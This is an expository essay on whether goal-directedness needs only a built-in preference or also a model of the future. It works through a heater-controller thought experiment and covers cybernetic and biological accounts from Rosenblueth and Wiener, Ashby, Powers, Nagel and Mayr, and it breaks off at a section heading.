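# What makes a system goal-directed: built-in preference or a model of the future

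## The question, with three heater controllers as an example

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends towards a particular outcome and keeps doing so when something gets in the way. People describe very different things this way: a thermostat that holds a room near a set temperature, a bacterium that swims towards oxygen, a rat that finds its way out of a maze. The rat may have some inner picture of the exit before it gets there, but hardly anyone thinks the thermostat pictures anything. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this difference matters. Some hold that a built-in preference for one outcome is enough, while others hold that the system must also anticipate the outcome, perhaps with the help of a model of the future in which it comes about.

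Part of the disagreement is about words. The cognitive scientist Pezzulo (2007), in *the kinds and roles of anticipations; implicit and explicit anticipations*, wrote that any goal-directed system is "necessarily anticipatory", because a representation of the goal drives it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, a theory of biological agency, put goal-directedness before anticipation. They call an organism goal-directed when it works to maintain the conditions for its own survival, and an agent when it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on possible futures. Pezzulo could agree with them on every detail of how an animal works and still deny that it can pursue goals without anticipating.

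### Preference and feedback

A preference here means only a standing tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others. It can be set by design, evolution or past learning, and it works without any forecast. The goal state is the condition the behaviour tends towards. In *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn give the thermostat's setting as their simplest case. They also allow a goal to be a range, such as a human body temperature of roughly 35 to 40 °C, or a gradient that ranks every state against every other.

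A marble in a bowl also ends up in the same place wherever it starts, but few people would say it has a goal. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the marble reaches the bottom without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise last. A heated room in winter, for example, drifts towards the outside temperature as soon as the heating stops. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a preferred state is still too weak a test, at least for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the cell produces its own standards of success, while the thermostat gets them from its user. This is a fair objection about whose goal it is, but it leaves open whether having a goal requires a forecast.

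Systems usually hold a goal state by negative feedback. They measure the gap between the present state and a reference state, and act to reduce it. A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, gives the example of a simplified car with cruise control set to 65 mph. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. A controller that sets the throttle from the desired speed alone therefore loses 5 mph on a 1% hill. A controller that reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mile per hour of shortfall loses only 5/101 mph on the same hill, without predicting it. This simple rule also leaves the car about 0.6 mph slow on the flat. Psychologists apply the same idea to animals. Tomasello's *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals.

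Plain feedback has a weakness whenever an action takes time to have its effect. The Pearson chapter compares this to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road just ahead.

### The three controllers

Heating is a good example because the delays are familiar. A furnace takes time to respond to the thermostat, the heat takes time to travel, and the thermostat takes time to warm up (How Everything Works, *What does the heat anticipator do on a furnace thermostat?*). As a result, the house overheats and then overcools.

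Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.5 °C a minute and goes on doing so for 4 minutes after it switches off. The target is 20 °C. Ignoring other gains and losses, the room will end its warm-up at

final temperature = temperature at switch-off + (warming rate × lag),

and with these figures the leftover heat comes to 0.5 × 4 = 2 °C. Three controllers run the heater.

Controller A switches the heater off when the thermometer reads 20 degrees, and leftover heat then warms the room to 22. Controller B adds that expected 2-degree rise to the reading and switches the heater off when the sum reaches 20, which happens at 18. The room then warms to 20. Controller C calculates nothing, because an installer wired it to switch off at 18. The room again warms to 20, and on every cold morning C does exactly what B does.

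Now suppose a new radiator cuts the lag to 2 minutes, so that the leftover heat is only 1 °C. C still switches off at 18 °C, and the room only reaches 19 °C. B, given the new lag, switches off at 19 °C, and the room reaches 20 °C. The two controllers also behave differently if the lag stays as it was and the target is raised to 22 °C, because B responds to the new target and C has no dial for setting one.

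| Controller | Switches off when | Final °C: lag 4 min, target 20 | Final °C: lag 2 min, target 20 | Final °C: lag 4 min, target 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the reading reaches the target | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| B | the reading plus the predicted leftover heat reaches the target | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| C | the reading reaches 18 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

All three controllers favour the same outcome in the original room. A overshoots, but it also works against departures from 20, turning the heat back on once the room has cooled below that temperature. Only B forecasts, but an observer could not tell B from C by watching them in the original room. The observer would have to change the room or look inside the controllers.

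B gets the right answer after the change only because someone enters the new lag or B can measure it. With the old lag, B would switch off at 18 and the temperature would stop rising at 19, just as with C. The installer could also correct C by rewiring it to switch off at 19. But the new lag corrects B for every target and warming rate, whereas C's installer has to recalculate the threshold for each combination. A long enough table of thresholds would let C match B in every case, and it is not obvious whether such a table would count as a model.

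Older household thermostats contain something close to controller C. A small part called the heat anticipator warms the temperature sensor while the furnace runs, so that the furnace shuts off a little early. InspectApedia's *How & Why to Adjust the Heat Anticipator on a Room Thermostat* quotes instructions from Honeywell, the manufacturer, to move the part down by 0.1 ampere if the furnace runs past the set temperature and up by 0.1 ampere if the furnace stops too soon. Despite its name, the heat anticipator does not forecast anything, and a person has to notice when the lag changes and adjust it.

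### Having a goal, representing it, predicting how to reach it

Writers on the subject often treat these three as the same thing, but the heaters show that they are distinct. A represented goal is an inner state that stands for the goal state and helps to produce the behaviour. A has one, in the modest sense that its dial setting stands for 20 °C and the controller compares the thermometer reading with it. That is enough for Pezzulo's argument, since he counts a set-point as a representation of the goal. A makes no predictions, while B has a represented goal and also makes predictions. C has neither, because the number inside it is 18, and 20 appears only in the installer's reasoning.

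When the room stops at 19°, one can say that C has missed its goal of 20° or that it has met its goal of switching off at 18°, and its behaviour fits both descriptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. Even that device fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°". To find a better answer, researchers can observe what a system does or search its internal states for a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls these the behavioural and mechanistic approaches. With the heaters, observing behaviour under changed conditions separates B from C, and so does inspecting their internal states. Both approaches are much harder with an animal or a large neural network.

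Anticipation is the most ambiguous of the terms. In the broad sense, it means acting now in a way that suits a future state. B and C both do this, since each shuts off the heater at the right moment for a room that will soon be two degrees warmer. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents and robots, uses a narrower sense, in which a system estimates the consequences of a candidate action before committing to it. Only B does that. Pezzulo's note leaves room for the broad sense, because it allows anticipatory behaviour without an explicit expectation. The claim that goals require anticipation is therefore much weaker under the broad sense than under the narrow one.

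B has a world model, which C lacks. A world model is information inside a system that can be used to predict the results of actions in the system's environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the formal definition used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and reward. It defines a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the chance of each next state for a given present state and action. A thermometer reading does not count because it describes only the present state. B's model consists of just a warming rate and a lag, but it can be used to predict the result of switching off the heater. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the predictions of any model good enough for simulation shift in a stable and sensible direction when the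 action changes. B's predictions do: switching off at 17 °C gives 19 °C, and switching off at 19 °C gives 21 °C. C's value of 18 °C is not enough by itself to make such predictions. An engineer could infer the 2 °C of leftover heat from it, but only if they already knew that the target was 20 °C.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that AI researchers have no consensus on what a world model is. Some use the term mainly for a compressed representation that helps a system interpret its present situation, and others for a way to simulate how the world will change. The question about goals concerns the second meaning.

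A system plans when it predicts the results of alternative actions, compares them and acts on the comparison. B does this in a rudimentary way if, each minute, it compares switching off now with waiting. At 17.5 °C, switching off now would give 19.5 °C and waiting a minute would give 20 °C, so it waits. At 18 °C, the comparison favours switching off. A system can also have a model without planning. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate the atmosphere well with no planner attached. It has a model of the future but no preference about it, the reverse of controller A.

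Some control engineering falls between B and C. The most common feedback controllers include a term that responds to how fast the error is changing. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter, describes this as anticipatory feedback that predicts future error. A heater controller of this kind might add four minutes' worth of the current warming rate to the thermometer reading and switch off when the total is 20. At 0.5 °C a minute, it switches off at 18. On a colder day, when the room gains only 0.25 °C a minute, it switches off at 19 and the room reaches 20, whereas with C the room would have stopped at 19. But if the lag is cut to 2 minutes at the original warming rate, the room stops at 19 under either controller, because the four minutes is fixed, just as C's threshold is. The controller extends a trend and has no information about what switching off will change. Whether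 to call that a forecast or a reflex seems partly a matter of taste.

### Three meanings of "goal-directed" in biology

Biologists face a similar confusion. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) separates three debates in which biologists attribute goals, and the same creature can count as having goals in one debate but not in another.

The oldest is the mid-twentieth-century debate about organisms in general. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel both wanted an objective account of what unites processes such as the growth of an embryo, the regulation of body heat and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Nagel's account relied on persistence (returning to a course after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes). Neither requires a mind, so an insect that flies towards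 light counts as goal-directed, and so does a bacterium moving towards oxygen.

Researchers who study animal cognition use the phrase much more strictly. For them, goal-directed behaviour stems from a mental representation of the goal, together with something like beliefs and desires. Their standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed is an insect flying to light, which follows a hard-wired instinct, unlike a rat in a maze. Appearances are a poor guide to which animals qualify. Okasha cites the *Portia* spider, which scans the terrain and then takes a long detour towards its prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider steers from moment to moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it appears to be planning. Its behaviour resembles controller B's, but its internal workings are closer to C's. Because behaviour can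 mislead in this way, the field relies heavily on experiments that alter the animal's situation.

In evolutionary explanation, what is called the goal is really a function, the contribution that a behaviour makes to survival and reproduction. Biologists say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha comments that the bee does not want anything, and that the sentence describes why the behaviour evolved, not what triggers it. A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Plankton that move up and down in the water each day respond mainly to light, but they probably benefit from something that goes along with light, such as escape from predators. The evolutionary explanation for the insect at the lamp may likewise not involve light.

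This way of talking also assumes that an organism's traits all serve one end. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The climb serves the parasite, so an observer who treated the ant as pursuing a single goal would misunderstand it.

Okasha doubts that the processes in the oldest debate form a natural kind. On this view, behaviour does not sufficiently determine which goal a process has, and a salmon can still be heading for its home stream after the stream has dried up. The most promising candidate for what unites the cases, if anything does, is an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. By that test, controller A would count as goal-directed even though it overshoots by two degrees, while controller C would not, even though it lands on 20.

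## The cybernetic view that correcting errors is enough

Controller A holds a room near 20 degrees without forecasting anything. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s, that is enough for having a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out this view and treated prediction as an optional refinement. Wiener and Bigelow had come to the subject through a forecasting problem. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they had tried during the war to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to work out where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as the reduction of a gap between the present state and an intended one.

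### The 1943 classification

The three authors classified behaviour by what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, without asking how the object works inside. They counted any change an outsider could detect as behaviour, and divided behaviour in four steps.

They first classified behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its response, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only uses energy that stays in the air around it.

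"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that science needs the idea of purpose because people who lift a glass of water choose the purpose and not the muscle contractions. It also denies that every machine has a purpose. Designers make a roulette wheel so that it will have none. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition, and a person can fire a gun at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose of its own.

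"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on. If they do, the paper calls it feedback behaviour, or teleological behaviour. This kind copes better with a moving target, but it can overcorrect. A light-seeking machine that overshoots gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The paper compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

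"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers prediction only at the last step of its classification, and only within the feedback class. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and no evidence suggests that it predicts where a moving source is going. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse will be. The paper calls this first-order prediction because the cat has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone, and using a sling or a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. A bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it information about space but not time. The paper suggests that a rat's or a dog's nervous system probably can't manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this limit may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

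On this scheme, the amoeba has a purpose just as the cat does. Controller A belongs with the amoeba and controller B with the cat. The authors wrote that each division picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that many other classifications were possible. The scheme therefore shows that one can define purpose usefully without mentioning forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a narrower definition that includes the cat and excludes the amoeba.

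### The striking snake

The scheme is inconsistent at its third step. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but they also included a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their main example was a snake striking at a frog, which happens so fast that a signal from the eye could hardly reach the muscles in time to alter the strike.

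They hinted at how to reconcile the two statements by saying that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake sees the frog before it strikes, even if it gets no signals afterwards. But a glimpse before the strike is not feedback as they defined it, because no remaining error controls the movement. Their other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, lacks even that glimpse. The person who set the machine aimed it, so either the purpose is that person's or a machine can have a purpose without feedback. At the end of the essay, they reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by its own error. This clarifies the terminology, but the snake's behaviour still counts as purposeful, so the general statement remains false of it.

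The same examples raise a problem for "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which places prediction only within the feedback class. Feedback can make up for a poor forecast, but a strike that cannot be corrected has to be right from the start. If the frog is moving, the snake has to allow for that in advance. The paper's own example of second-order prediction, throwing a stone at a moving target, does not fit the feedback class, because the thrower cannot correct the stone once it has left the hand. Similarly, none of the three controllers in the heater example can do anything about the last two degrees of warming after switch-off, which is why B's forecast helps.

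This suggests that feedback and prediction are two ways of reaching a goal, and that either can occur without the other. It does not refute the central claim about the amoeba and the thermostat.

### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). One of his objections was that a motionless object with other things moving around it would count as "behaving", since its relation to its surroundings changes. The classification can answer this objection because the object supplies no energy, which makes its behaviour passive, and only active behaviour can count as purposeful.

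Taylor had a more serious objection to the word "correlation", which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) did not define. He took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Almost any end state meets that condition. For example, a car that runs out of petrol beside an oak tree has reached a definite spatial relation to the oak. Taylor suspected that people can identify the goal of an inanimate process only by implicitly bringing in human purposes.

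Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Gary Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls guides the car. Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness* that they also pointed out that a weapon might turn out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention.

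The weapon is a good answer to the charge that a machine's purpose is merely its designer's, because here the two purposes differ. The car is less convincing because the example states the car's purpose in its opening words, and Taylor wanted to know how anyone establishes that purpose. If the man keeps to the road, a car built to run him down and a car built to follow the road may behave alike for miles.

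Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. He noted that Taylor and other critics had objected mostly to the cyberneticists' refusal to look inside the system and to their choice of the word "teleological".

### Ashby's homeostat

In a working thermostat, someone has connected the error to the right correction. If the connection were reversed, the same parts would heat a hot room. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a system could find the right connections for itself, and he built a machine to show that a system could do this without foresight.

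Ashby started from what he called essential variables, the quantities that an animal has to keep within limits to stay alive. One is the concentration of glucose in the blood. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent the animal is harmed in other ways. When the level drops to around 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. For Ashby, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and he applied this to learned behaviour as well. A kitten may walk straight into a fire or sit too far away to get warm, but an experienced cat moves nearer as the fire burns down and further away as it flares up, so that its skin stays at a comfortable temperature.

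The homeostat is a machine with four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, which turns their magnets. Settings in each unit determine the strength and direction of each incoming current's effect. Depending on these settings, the magnets either settle at the centre and return there after a push, or move further and further from it after a small one.

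Unlike a set of linked thermostats, the homeostat changes its own settings when a magnet swings too far. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position, which replaces the old settings with new ones. Ashby had taken the values for these settings from a published table of random numbers. If the magnet stays that far out, the switch steps again. Once a combination of settings brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stops. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

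In one demonstration, Ashby ran a single unit that acted on itself. When he reversed a connection, the magnet became unstable, and the first new setting the machine switched to happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, stepped through some settings and became stable again. When he removed the fibre, it lost its stability because the new settings suited the tied magnets. He also trained the machine by forcing a third magnet to an extreme position whenever the second magnet moved in the same direction as the first. After two such punishments, the second magnet moved in the opposite direction to the first, as he wanted.

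Nothing in Ashby's homeostat predicts what a new setting will do. In his definition of trial and error, each trial is not related to the last, "nor better than it, but only different". The homeostat is still more flexible than ordinary feedback. Ashby compared it with an autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. After a small disturbance, the autopilot would keep increasing the roll to the very end. A homeostat in its place would increase the roll only until it was large enough to trigger a change of settings. Di Paolo (2006) describes a later robot that works on the same principle. It steers towards light and has to keep the activity of its artificial neurons within bounds. It can adapt after an experimenter swaps its left and right visual inputs.

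The homeostat can detect a bad setting only after it has taken effect. Ashby allowed for this by placing the trigger well inside the fatal limits, so that an organism can survive some failures. This works when trouble builds up slowly, but a plane close to the ground may not have time for three wrong settings. The search is also blind, so if only one of the 390,625 combinations were stable, the machine might step hundreds of thousands of times before finding it. Speed and safety are strong reasons for an animal to have some foresight, but the homeostat returns to the same condition without any, even after disturbances that its builder never planned for.

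### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Philosophers of science meanwhile tried to say what torpedoes, kidneys and thermostats have in common. Tugby groups R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel together as defenders of what Nagel called the system-property theory. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how it is organised now, not on its history or anyone's intentions. A device that came together by accident could therefore have a goal if it worked in the right way.

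The right way to define goal-directedness is by plasticity (reaching one outcome by many routes) and persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance). A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated, and the system has to cope only with disturbances within some range.

Nagel's example, which Okasha retells, is how the body keeps the water content of human blood at about 90 per cent. Ashby lists the mechanisms. When the blood is short of water, the body sweats less, makes less saliva and excretes less urine. Thirst increases, and the tissues pass some of their water into the bloodstream. When there is too much water, these changes reverse. None of them requires the body to predict a future shortage. The process is plastic because it gets back to 90 per cent from above or below and by several routes. It is persistent because a loss of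 water through sweating sets off changes that make up for it.

In Sommerhoff's version, an action is directed at an outcome, roughly, if in different circumstances the action would have changed in just the way needed to bring that outcome about. Conant and Ashby, who later argued that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, called his account of regulation perhaps the most general.

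The marble in a bowl also passes both tests, since it comes back after a push. Nagel therefore added a third condition, orthogonality, which he adapted from Sommerhoff. It requires the variables that control the process to be independent at any given moment, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the other. Blood can be short of water while diseased kidneys go on excreting freely, so it takes a special arrangement of organs to match excretion to the amount of water in the blood. The marble fails this condition because the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity fix the force pulling it back at every distance from the bottom.

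Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but it does seem to capture the difference between a marble and a kidney. But it depends on how the parts of a system relate to each other, and the 1943 paper was meant to leave the parts out. The paper's own way of excluding the marble would be the energy test, which resembles Heylighen and Joslyn's point that the marble does no work. That test also excludes the soaring bird, however, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose.

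Ashby made the problem harder for himself by claiming that all isolated systems whose present state fixes their next one move towards equilibrium. The notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quote this claim and call it an overstatement, because some chaotic systems never settle. But if even most systems settle somewhere, settling cannot be what makes a system goal-directed. Unlike a marble, which cannot reshape the bowl it settles in, the homeostat changes its own connections when they lead to the wrong place.

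### Direction from an outside field

Another response is to count the marble as goal-directed. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness and argue that the guidance comes from a field, a larger structure that surrounds the system and directs it. On their view, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed because gravity directs it. They reserve agency for systems that direct themselves through fields of their own, such as the large patterns of brain activity that steer the smaller centres controlling movement.

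Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle rolling a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones and through grass, and returns to that course when something knocks it aside. It steers by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that an inner map or a stored sequence of footsteps would be more fragile, since one error could send the beetle off in the wrong direction for good. The beetle can recover from any mistake because it can always check its course against the sky.

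The shields are good evidence that the beetle needs outside information to keep its course, but weaker evidence that the light supplies the goal. The same sky would guide the beetle back towards the pile just as well, so something about the beetle makes it leave. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that a field alone does not determine whether something inside it behaves in a goal-directed way. They also mention neurons whose activity matches "celestial snapshots", which look very much like an inner reference to compare with the present view.

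Babcock and McShea also count a swimmer's movement away from the shore in a rip current as goal-directed, though not as the act of an agent, even if the swimmer is trying to get back to the beach. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Used this way, "goal-directed" no longer has anything to do with what the system tends to bring about by its own efforts. The theory does keep forecasts out of goal-directedness, but it keeps preference out as well.

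### Powers and the control of perception

The engineer William Powers instead placed the goal inside the organism. His theory holds that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. In 1978, he described the 1943 essay as one of the attempts to find a middle way between B. F. Skinner's view of behaviour as the product of outside forces and Abraham Maslow's talk of higher motivations. Yin (2013) defends Powers's theory in detail in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*.

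A control system in this sense is a negative feedback loop in which a comparator subtracts what the system senses from a reference signal, the value that the sensed variable should have. A thermostat is such a system because it varies its output as much as necessary to hold one input, the temperature at its sensor, steady. An electric fan is not, because it controls its output and senses nothing. Over a winter, a thermostat keeps the indoor temperature nearly constant while its output rises and falls with the weather outside, which it never senses. An observer would therefore find no rule that leads from its input to its output.

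Yin uses this to argue against explaining movement by prediction. Wind, slopes and stiff door handles all affect what a movement achieves. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein remarked that ten identical commands in a row to a runner's muscles would produce ten different ugly steps. One proposal is that the brain predicts the disturbances and calculates how to counter them. Yin thinks this is hopeless and unnecessary. A thermostat works equally well with a fire in the bedroom or snow on the roof, because it only has to detect that the room is too warm or too cold.

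This is a strong argument about disturbances that nobody can foresee, but it does not cover the delay in a system's own effects, which can be quite predictable. Controller A ignores the weather, as Yin recommends, and still overshoots, while B, which adds a small forecast to the same thermometer reading, does not. Yin may be right that a thermostat that tried to work out the necessary heat from the colour of the leaves and the time of year would fail even with a powerful computer. But B shows that a controller can forecast and still use feedback.

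Yin also calls the 1943 models "fatally flawed", arguing that the people who proposed them did not understand how control systems operate. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of signals from the goal, as if the goal were always an external object like a ship or a mouse. In Powers's loop, the only signal from outside carries information about the present state, and the goal is the reference signal. Cziko had complained in *The Things We Do*, the book that contains his chapter on engineering, that cybernetics never made clear how a system represents a purpose or where the purpose comes from. In Powers's loop, the reference signal is how the system represents its purpose. As for where the purpose comes from, Yin says that a user sets a thermostat's reference, whereas an organism's is its own and other people can alter it only indirectly, for instance by depriving the animal of food.

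Yin describes the thermostat's set temperature as "a representation of a future state" that contains no information about how to behave, and so agrees with Pezzulo about set-points. In Tomasello's feedback-based account of agency, organisms already pursued goals when they gained the ability to imagine actions before choosing one.

### Goals that do not exist, and goals that nobody can single out

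Under the 1943 definition, the salmon's goal is a final condition in which it stands in a certain relation to its home stream. If the stream has dried up, there is nothing for the salmon to stand in that relation to and nothing to send it signals. This is awkward for the definition, because it seems wrong to say that the salmon stopped having a goal on the day the water disappeared. Tugby discusses the wider problem of failure. If a system has a goal because it has been seen to reach one in various ways, it is unclear whether systems that rarely or never succeed have goals.

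Defenders of the view can appeal to what would have happened, but Tugby shows how easily such statements fail. They can say that the salmon would have reached the stream if it had still been there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, which would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. But suppose the cat's owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would have gone for the salmon, so the statement about the mouse is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. Requiring the cat to keep the same desires throughout avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with a bird of prey that always aims to kill and, through some regular fault, always wounds. What the bird would do wrongly suggests that its goal is to wound. One can add the condition that there are no obstacles, but nobody can list every possible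 obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents success, it becomes a tautology to say that the cat would succeed without obstacles.

Tugby therefore thinks philosophers should consider treating goal-directedness as a real property of systems, one that explains what they would do and does not reduce to it. This would account for the salmon case, but it would also give up the promise of explaining purpose by ordinary mechanism, which made the cybernetic view attractive.

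Powers's theory has a simpler explanation of how a system can have a goal it never reaches: the goal is a reference inside the system. With a window open in January, controller A may run all night without getting the room to 20 degrees, but its goal is still 20 because the dial is set there. If the salmon carries a reference, such as the smell of its home water, it can keep searching for a match whether or not the stream still exists. Tugby objects to replies of this kind that it is hard to see how simple systems can literally have inner representations. That is a fair worry if a representation must be a mind-like picture of the stream, but if it need only be a quantity that the system compares with its input, the thermostat already has one.

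Another difficulty is that many goals can fit the same behaviour. Scheffler's cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and its crouching fits both goals. In such cases, Powers and his followers disturb the variable that the system may be controlling and see whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. For example, experimenters can use lamps to change the light around plankton that rise and sink each day, while leaving other conditions alone. Okasha notes that the philosopher Larry Wright cited such experiments as the way to show that the plankton's goal is a steady level of light.

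The method works less well on the homeostat. When the settings are good, the currents return a magnet that has been pushed 20 degrees to the centre, which suggests that the centre is its goal. But the stepping switch, which rewires the machine, stops as soon as the magnets stay within 45 degrees, so the rewiring selects only for staying inside those limits. Ashby admitted that with some ingenuity one could devise arrangements in which the rewiring ends although the system is not stable. It is therefore unclear whether the machine's goal is to bring the magnets to the centre or only to keep them within the limits.

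Putting down cream shows that the cat likes cream, and releasing a mouse shows that it hunts mice. The cat had both of these standing preferences while it crouched at the hole. To find out which one was keeping it there, an experimenter would need to know what the cat was comparing the empty hole with.

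## The biological view that evolved goals need no foresight

No one sets an animal's goals the way a person sets a thermostat, so biologists who speak of such goals have usually explained them by natural selection. A turtle that swims ashore to lay her eggs need not picture the eggs or the beach. In earlier generations, turtles that came ashore left more offspring than those that stayed at sea, and their descendants inherited whatever in the body produces the journey. That machinery exists before the turtle sets off, and it brings about one outcome rather than others. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argued that natural selection, itself a mechanical process, accounts for the end-directed structures and processes of organisms. He thought biologists could not do without explanations that appeal to ends.

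On this view, goals are much older than foresight, and a bacterium or an embryo can have a goal without the ability to predict. Selection may have given some animals that ability, and it may help them reach their goals.

### Teleonomy

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness that organisms owe to natural selection. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the term's history. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to say that an animal's behaviour is directed at food or escape without implying that this future outcome causes the behaviour. He thought an observer could recognise such a goal just by watching the animal. Evolutionary history then explains how the genes accumulated the information that organises the animal, as some variants reproduced more than others.

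Nahas complains that Pittendrigh never explained what makes an organised thing goal-directed. Pittendrigh held that everything organised, including armies and rooms, is organised with respect to some end. But a tidy room's end is that of the person who tidied it. Organisms can't get their ends from natural selection in the same way, because selection has no ends of its own.

### Mayr's three kinds of process

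Mayr tried to put the source of direction inside the organism. In *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992), he separated processes that a program guides from those that reach an end through natural laws alone, which he called "teleomatic". A falling stone stops at the ground and a river reaches the sea, but these are end points rather than goals. In an interview for Web of Stories, he gave the example of a red-hot piece of iron that cools to room temperature. The marble in the bowl, a difficult case for the cyberneticists' successors, is also teleomatic.

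Mayr called a process "teleonomic" if it is directed by a program, which he defined as "coded or prearranged information" that leads the process to a goal. The salmon's journey and the growth of an embryo are examples. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. Some programs are closed, with complete instructions in the DNA. Others are open to experience. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent, but learns soon after hatching which object to follow. Mayr also recognised programs outside the genes. A turkey's courtship display comes from circuits in its nervous system, which developed under genetic control but now work independently.

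Mayr had a third category, "purposive", which Okasha reports he reserved for behaviour in which an animal mentally represents a goal and acts to attain it. Mayr thought many mammals and birds did this. He counted both teleonomic and purposive behaviour as goal-directed, so in his view only some goal-directed behaviour requires foresight.

Mayr gave feedback only a supporting role. He accepted that it corrects an embryo's development when something disturbs it, but he thought the essential thing was the mechanism that starts the process and sets its endpoint. In Nahas's comparison, a person sets a thermostat's temperature and feedback maintains it, while in an organism the program sets the goal.

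The programs Mayr describes are records of past success, because selection adjusts each one according to the value of the end points that earlier versions reached. His statement that the end point is "foreseen in the program" fits this account awkwardly, since taken literally it would make every teleonomic process anticipatory. Mayr was also firm that selection itself sets no future goals.

In Mayr's definition, a program contains a blueprint of the goal as well as instructions for using it. Controller C has an instruction but no blueprint, since nothing in it stands for 20 degrees. An inherited reflex might easily be like that. If a blueprint is necessary, many of the instincts that Mayr called teleonomic may not qualify. If it is not, there is as much reason to say that C has a goal as that an insect does.

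### The knee reflex and the invisible program

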